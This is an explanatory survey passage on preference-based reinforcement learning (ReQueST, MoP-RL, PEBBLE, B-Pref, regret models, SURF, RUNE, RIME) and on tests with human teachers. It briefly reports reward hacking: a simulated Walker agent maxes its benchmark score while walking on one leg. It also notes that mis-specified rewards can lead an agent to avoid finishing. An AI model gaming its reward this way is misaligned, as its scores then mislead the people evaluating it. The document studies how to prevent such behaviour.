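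Some dangers also have no nearly unsafe states to record. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, for example, is safe until it lets go. The researchers suggest recording falls of plastic cups and hoping that the dynamics model generalizes to porcelain. Other tasks, such as helicopter aerobatics, need experts even to explore safely, so few people could provide the recordings.

Checking the finished agent before deployment was harder than the method implies. In the 3D study, the learned simulator was not accurate enough to run the agent in and count its mistakes. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long sequences could degrade into a jumble of colors. The reward model's error on held-out sketches also poorly predicted the agent's performance, much as researchers building on T-REX found for held-out preferences. The 3D study's researchers instead chose the reward model's settings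 by running agents in the environment that stood in for the real world, which they acknowledged would not be possible in a real application.

Planning was also slow. An episode of 900 steps represents about 15 seconds of play, but the agent took about 15 minutes to complete one using 50 machines. A real vehicle would need a much faster planner.

### Comparisons and human driving in the learned simulator

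In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) kept the learned simulator but changed the questions, because they considered labeling every state a heavy burden. In their method, MoP-RL, people compare two imagined trajectories, and the reward model is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The trajectories take almost no extra computation because the planner already generates them while searching for good actions. T-REX's first author, Daniel Brown, is a co-author. The method can also apply his D-REX inside the simulator, so that the noisy imitations never run on a real robot.

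MoP-RL gathers the data for its dynamics model through random actions or a policy that seeks out unfamiliar states. On a task with a cliff, either method could send the agent over the edge. MoP-RL's main advantage over methods such as PEBBLE is that it needs less experience in the environment.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) reran ReQueST on Car Racing with a real user and measured how long the user had to wait. Constructing one 50-step query took 3 minutes and 14 seconds. The best ReQueST model needed 75 queries, which took about four hours to compute, in addition to 102 minutes of labeling.

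In their alternative, the user drives inside the learned simulator and goes off the road on purpose to produce examples of danger. Ten drives of about 30 seconds each replaced all the constructed queries. With the same three labels, the agents had a higher average return at every amount of feedback tested, but over ten trials the difference between the best models was only weakly significant (p = 0.06). The agents spent no less time on the grass. The evidence that the method saves time is stronger, at least for tasks that a person can steer by keyboard.

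Replacing the labels with comparisons helped more. After about 20 minutes of either kind of feedback, agents trained on comparisons clearly outperformed those trained on labels. This result and the failure of the three labels in the 3D arena suggest that the labels were a weak part of the original design.

Comparisons alone did not make the car safer, so Kazantzidis and colleagues had the user first say whether each clip was safe. If only one was safe, it won with a training label of 1. If both were safe, the user chose one, and the winner's label was 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.75 fits best when the two clips' returns differ by log 3, or about 1.1, and a larger gap increases the loss. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the returns of safe and unsafe clips further apart. The car learned to slow down in bends and spent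 significantly less time on the grass than with plain comparisons, though it covered less road than the best agent trained on plain comparisons. Two unsafe clips count as equal, however, so the model gets no direct information about which accident is worse.

The extra safety depends on correct answers. The method failed when the researchers deliberately corrupted more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips. A second person disagreed with the first on only about 2% of such answers, but both skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, partly because the simulator had produced images that made no sense.

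This study also leaves the first step of ReQueST partly unsolved. The researchers recorded 600 games for the simulator and sometimes deliberately drove onto the grass to represent past accidents. For real machines, they propose controlled substitutes for accidents, such as having a vehicle stop gently against foam barriers.

### The authors

Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the paper with Shane Legg and Jan Leike of DeepMind. Reddy did the work during an internship at DeepMind. By January 2022, when the 3D study appeared, Leike had moved to OpenAI, but Legg was still at DeepMind.

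Siddharth Reddy continued to study how to infer what a person wants from limited signals. Reddy's publication list on csauthors.net includes a 2022 PhD thesis on assistive interfaces that learn with a human in the loop and a 2023 paper on interfaces that adapt to their users through offline reinforcement learning.

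## PEBBLE: teaching an agent with fewer comparisons

PEBBLE is designed for settings where a person can compare clips while the agent trains but has only about an hour to spare. The agent can make mistakes freely, usually in a simulator, so the main limit is the number of comparisons the person can make. Lee and colleagues tried to learn more from each comparison by making the first clips more useful to compare and by letting the agent reuse all its past experience. The name is a loose abbreviation of "unsupervised pre-training and preference-based learning via relabeling experience".

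### Exploration before the first question

An untrained agent acts at random. If a simulated robot only twitches on the floor, a person can hardly say which of two clips is better, and the answer tells the reward model little. Ibarz and colleagues avoided this problem with expert demonstrations, which are often hard to get. PEBBLE instead begins with a period of exploration that needs no human input. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent's reward for reaching a state s is

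$$r(s) = \log \lVert s - s_k \rVert$$

where s_k is the k-th nearest neighbor of s among all the states stored so far. At a distance of 2 from that neighbor, the reward is 0.69. At a distance of 0.1, it is −2.30. The agent therefore earns more by reaching states unlike the ones it already knows, and it learns to move in varied and more coherent ways. This reward has no connection to the task. Its purpose is to give the person different kinds of behavior to compare.

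### Choosing the clips

The ideal query would be the one whose answer most improves the final agent, but finding it would require predicting how the agent would train after every possible answer. Lee and colleagues compared three cheaper rules:

- Uniform sampling picks pairs of segments at random.
- Disagreement sampling is the 2017 rule of favoring pairs on which several reward models differ most.
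- Entropy sampling favors pairs for which the predicted preference is closest to 50–50.

The two uncertainty rules can select different pairs. If three reward models all give segment A a 50% chance of being preferred, the entropy is as high as possible, but the models don't disagree. If they give 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the models disagree. PEBBLE uses entropy sampling by default. Unlike ReQueST, it selects only from behavior the agent has produced.

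On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, PEBBLE collects answers to 140 queries in a session every 20,000 steps, so a budget of 1,400 queries lasts ten sessions. If training continues after that, the reward model receives no more corrections.

### Relabeling old experience

PEBBLE trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. SAC stores each step in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so one step can contribute to many updates. A critic network estimates how much reward will follow an action in a given state. SAC then shifts the policy toward actions with high estimates, with a bonus for varied actions.

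The difficulty is that the buffer also stores rewards, and these go out of date whenever the reward model changes. For a stored step with reward r, the critic learns to predict the target

$$y = r + \gamma V(s')$$

where γ is the discount factor and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. Suppose the reward model gave a step 0.2 when the agent took it, and the next state's value is 5. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.2 + 4.95 = 5.15. After a new round of answers, the model gives the same step −0.4, so the target should be 4.55. Without a correction, the critic would keep learning 5.15 from a judgment that the reward model no longer makes.

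PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. This takes some computation but no human time. It also lets the agent learn the task from the steps it stored during exploration, since those steps now have task rewards.

### Results with a simulated teacher

The main experiments used a simulated teacher that never made a mistake. They compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, the researchers' own version of the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm, on making three robots, Cheetah, Walker and the four-legged Quadruped, run or walk. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 queries. Each method is compared with its own upper limit because SAC generally learns from less experience than PPO, whatever the source of the reward.

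Exploration also helped Preference PPO on Quadruped and Walker, so that part of the advantage does not depend on off-policy learning.

The researchers then tested six tasks from Meta-world, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. PEBBLE matched SAC with the true reward on all six and beat Preference PPO, but these tasks needed many more answers. The budgets were 2,500 to 10,000 queries for closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. At the 2017 paper's rate of about 1,000 answers an hour, 1,400 answers take almost an hour and a half, and 50,000 take 50 hours. These results show that the algorithm works with a tireless teacher, but only the smaller budgets are realistic for one person.

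The researchers removed parts of the method on Quadruped, with 1,400 queries, to see which mattered. Relabeling greatly improved performance, and adding exploration improved it further. Choosing queries by either uncertainty rule worked better than choosing them at random on Quadruped and generally on the harder manipulation tasks, but it made little difference on Walker, Cheetah and the easier manipulation tasks. The agent also learned more from segments of many steps than from single steps, probably because longer segments give the reward model more context.

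### Results with the authors as teachers

In the human experiments, the researchers themselves were the teachers. They watched one-second clips and spent at most an hour on each behavior. With 50 queries, they taught a cart to swing a pole and the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip. With 200, they taught Quadruped to wave a front leg. They could also choose which leg it waved or which way it spun, which suggests that their answers controlled the result.

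The 2017 backflip took 900 queries. The drop to 50 is impressive, but the two teams used different teachers and learning algorithms, so this is not a controlled comparison.

Another test concerned reward hacking. An agent trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward for Walker got the maximum score while walking on only one leg. After 200 human answers, a PEBBLE agent walked on both legs. The benchmark score could not show this improvement, because the one-legged gait already had the maximum. The evidence for all these behaviors is therefore video, judged by people who knew the method well and what they wanted to see.

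### Teachers who make mistakes

Any method looks better with a teacher who is always right than it would with people. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replaced this ideal teacher with several flawed ones. Each differs from the ideal in one respect, so researchers can trace a drop in performance to a particular flaw.

| Simulated teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the higher true return |
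| Stochastic | Picks at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model |
| Mistake | Answers like the oracle, then reverses 10% of its answers |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both segments have low returns |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two returns are close |

The myopic teacher multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each step back from the end of the clip. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight.

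PEBBLE outperformed the older method in most tests on two walking and two manipulation tasks. However, both methods often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. One reason is that unexpected answers produce larger corrections. If the reward model rightly gives A a 95% chance of winning, a mistaken answer produces a correction 19 times as large as a correct answer does. A small budget makes this worse, because there are few other answers to outweigh the mistake.

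Lee and colleagues softened the labels from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05, much as the 2017 method did, but this barely helped. An error rate of 10% is not especially high, since even the majority votes of T-REX's Mechanical Turk workers were wrong on 12% to 41% of pairs. But the mistaken teacher reverses obvious answers as often as close ones, while real people probably make more mistakes when the clips are similar.

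On Quadruped, skipped and tied answers worked better than the oracle's perfect choices. Ties probably helped because the oracle must pick a winner even when two returns are almost identical, and the loss then keeps pushing the predicted returns apart. A tie trains the network to bring them together. Skipping removes pairs in which neither clip shows anything worth learning. "About the same" and "can't tell" are therefore useful buttons for someone using PEBBLE.

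### Do people add up rewards?

All these simulated teachers, however flawed, judge a clip by the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people often judge something else. For example, one clip might show a car speeding toward a brick wall and end just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping with a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty and the second contains a small one, so the first has the higher total reward even though its car is about to crash.

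Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behavior. When actions have predictable results, it is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where R(σ) is the segment's return and V* is the return that the best policy would collect from a given state onward. Suppose every step costs 1 and the agent starts five steps from its goal, so V* is −5. Two steps toward the goal lead to a state worth −3, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away lead to a state worth −7, and the regret is 4. Both segments have a return of −2, so the usual formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Putting regret into the same formula gives the first segment a 98% chance.

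To see which account fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught 50 workers on Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a grid and collected 1,812 comparisons. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, against 0.69 for guessing. When the researchers learned rewards from about 18 to 90 of these answers, the regret version produced a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both versions always did. The regret version did better on the smaller training sets even though the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward version, which otherwise did worse than acting at random.

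The objection is therefore strongest when answers are few, which is the situation PEBBLE was built for. But regret also has problems. It assumes that people can recognize the best behavior, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will be less true of people with little expertise. They also suspect that instructions and interface design can lead people to judge either decisions or outcomes. Regret is also harder to compute, because V* depends on the reward that the program is trying to learn. Their algorithm relied on an approximation and a simple linear reward.

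*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret while the program assumes they are adding up rewards. The program would then learn how far each step falls short of the best one, which is 0 for a best step and negative for any other. In principle, an agent maximizing the total of these values would still choose the best steps. The wrong assumption is riskier in tasks that can end early, because comparisons don't fix the overall level of the reward. Every step can come out slightly positive, and the agent then collects more reward by never finishing.

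### What later methods changed

Many later methods keep PEBBLE's basic loop and repair one part of it.

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of answers needed. When the reward model assigns a high probability, typically above 99%, to a person preferring one of two unlabeled segments, SURF trains on that prediction as if it were an answer. It also cuts shorter pieces out of the clips people have judged, assuming they would judge a slightly shifted or shortened clip the same way. With a simulated teacher, SURF needed 400 queries to open a window about as well as an agent with the true reward, while PEBBLE had needed 2,500. Park and colleagues write that even 1,000 queries take a person only a few minutes, but at the 2017 rate they would take an hour.

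PEBBLE explores mainly at the start of training, and without regard to the task. RUNE, which Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) presented in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, adds a bonus for states and actions on which the reward models disagree. The bonus shrinks during training. With 10,000 queries on the sweeping task, the average success rate was 0.8 for PEBBLE and 1 for RUNE. However, each average covers only five runs, and a single complete failure among five would produce the spread reported for PEBBLE. With 5,000 queries on unlocking a door, the rate was 0.66 for PEBBLE and 0.80 for RUNE, again with large differences between runs.

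RIME, by Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), is designed to handle wrong answers. It leaves out answers that are very unlikely according to the reward model and reverses the least likely ones. It also trains the reward model to predict the exploration reward before the first session. PEBBLE keeps the explored policy but resets the critic after exploration, and Cheng and colleagues found that performance then dropped sharply, especially with noisy answers. RIME outperformed earlier methods when the simulated teacher made errors. However, when the reward model is wrong, RIME may leave out or reverse the correct answers that would improve the model most. It reduces this risk by accepting less likely answers early in training than it does later.

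An answer can also be correct and informative but of no use to the agent. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that queries chosen to improve the reward model overall may concern behavior barely related to the current policy. Their method, QPA, favors queries about what the agent is doing now, and it needed fewer answers and less experience. RL-VLM-F instead reduces the need for human answers by using a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, as the teacher.

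PEBBLE was still a standard baseline in 2025, though newer methods were expected to beat it. *PB$^2$* (2025) compares its results with those of PEBBLE, RUNE, QPA and RIME. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still discusses PEBBLE first in its account of methods that collect answers during training.

### Tests with other people and real robots

Most of this progress has been shown with simulated teachers. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors. Of those that did involve people, only 41% included non-experts.

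They then ran such a test themselves, with 16 participants and PEBBLE as the baseline. Before anyone answers a question, their method, SDP, records random behavior and trains the reward model to give all of it the lowest possible reward. With 40 answers for swinging up a pendulum and 48 for swinging up a pole on a cart, SDP either learned significantly faster than PEBBLE or performed significantly better at the end. Both tasks are simple, and 12 of the participants had a background in AI. A trial on one task took 1 to 1.5 hours and involved fewer than 100 answers across the two methods, so an hour of teaching may not be enough to collect 1,000 answers.

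*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a harder test, in which five volunteers gave 400 answers about a window-opening task. PEBBLE struggled, while a method that started from a rough hand-written reward learned faster and succeeded more often. The comparison favors the newer method because PEBBLE had no such reward to start from. The volunteers also saw each clip's total reward, so their answers were not fully independent of it.

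People's answers can be uneven in ways that the simulated teachers in B-Pref don't reproduce. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated individual segments, and some used certain ratings only once. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still describes reward models as sensitive to sparse or noisy answers, and proposes pooling the answers of people with similar preferences.

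PEBBLE's experiments were all in simulation. The closest evidence from real robots comes from *CRED* (2026), a different method for choosing comparisons. Participants compared six pairs of robot trajectories per task, and the researchers then tested the learned rewards on real robots in tabletop and navigation tasks. This shows that a reward learned from a few comparisons can guide a real robot, but CRED did not test on a real robot PEBBLE's long cycle of acting, asking for comparisons and retraining.

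### The authors

Kimin Lee and Laura Smith contributed equally to PEBBLE and wrote it with Pieter Abbeel at the University of California, Berkeley. Later that year, the three wrote B-Pref with Anca Dragan, who had also worked on ReQueST. Lee and Abbeel then contributed to two of the best-known improvements to PEBBLE. They jointly supervised RUNE and wrote SURF with researchers from the South Korean university KAIST, the University of Michigan and LG AI Research.
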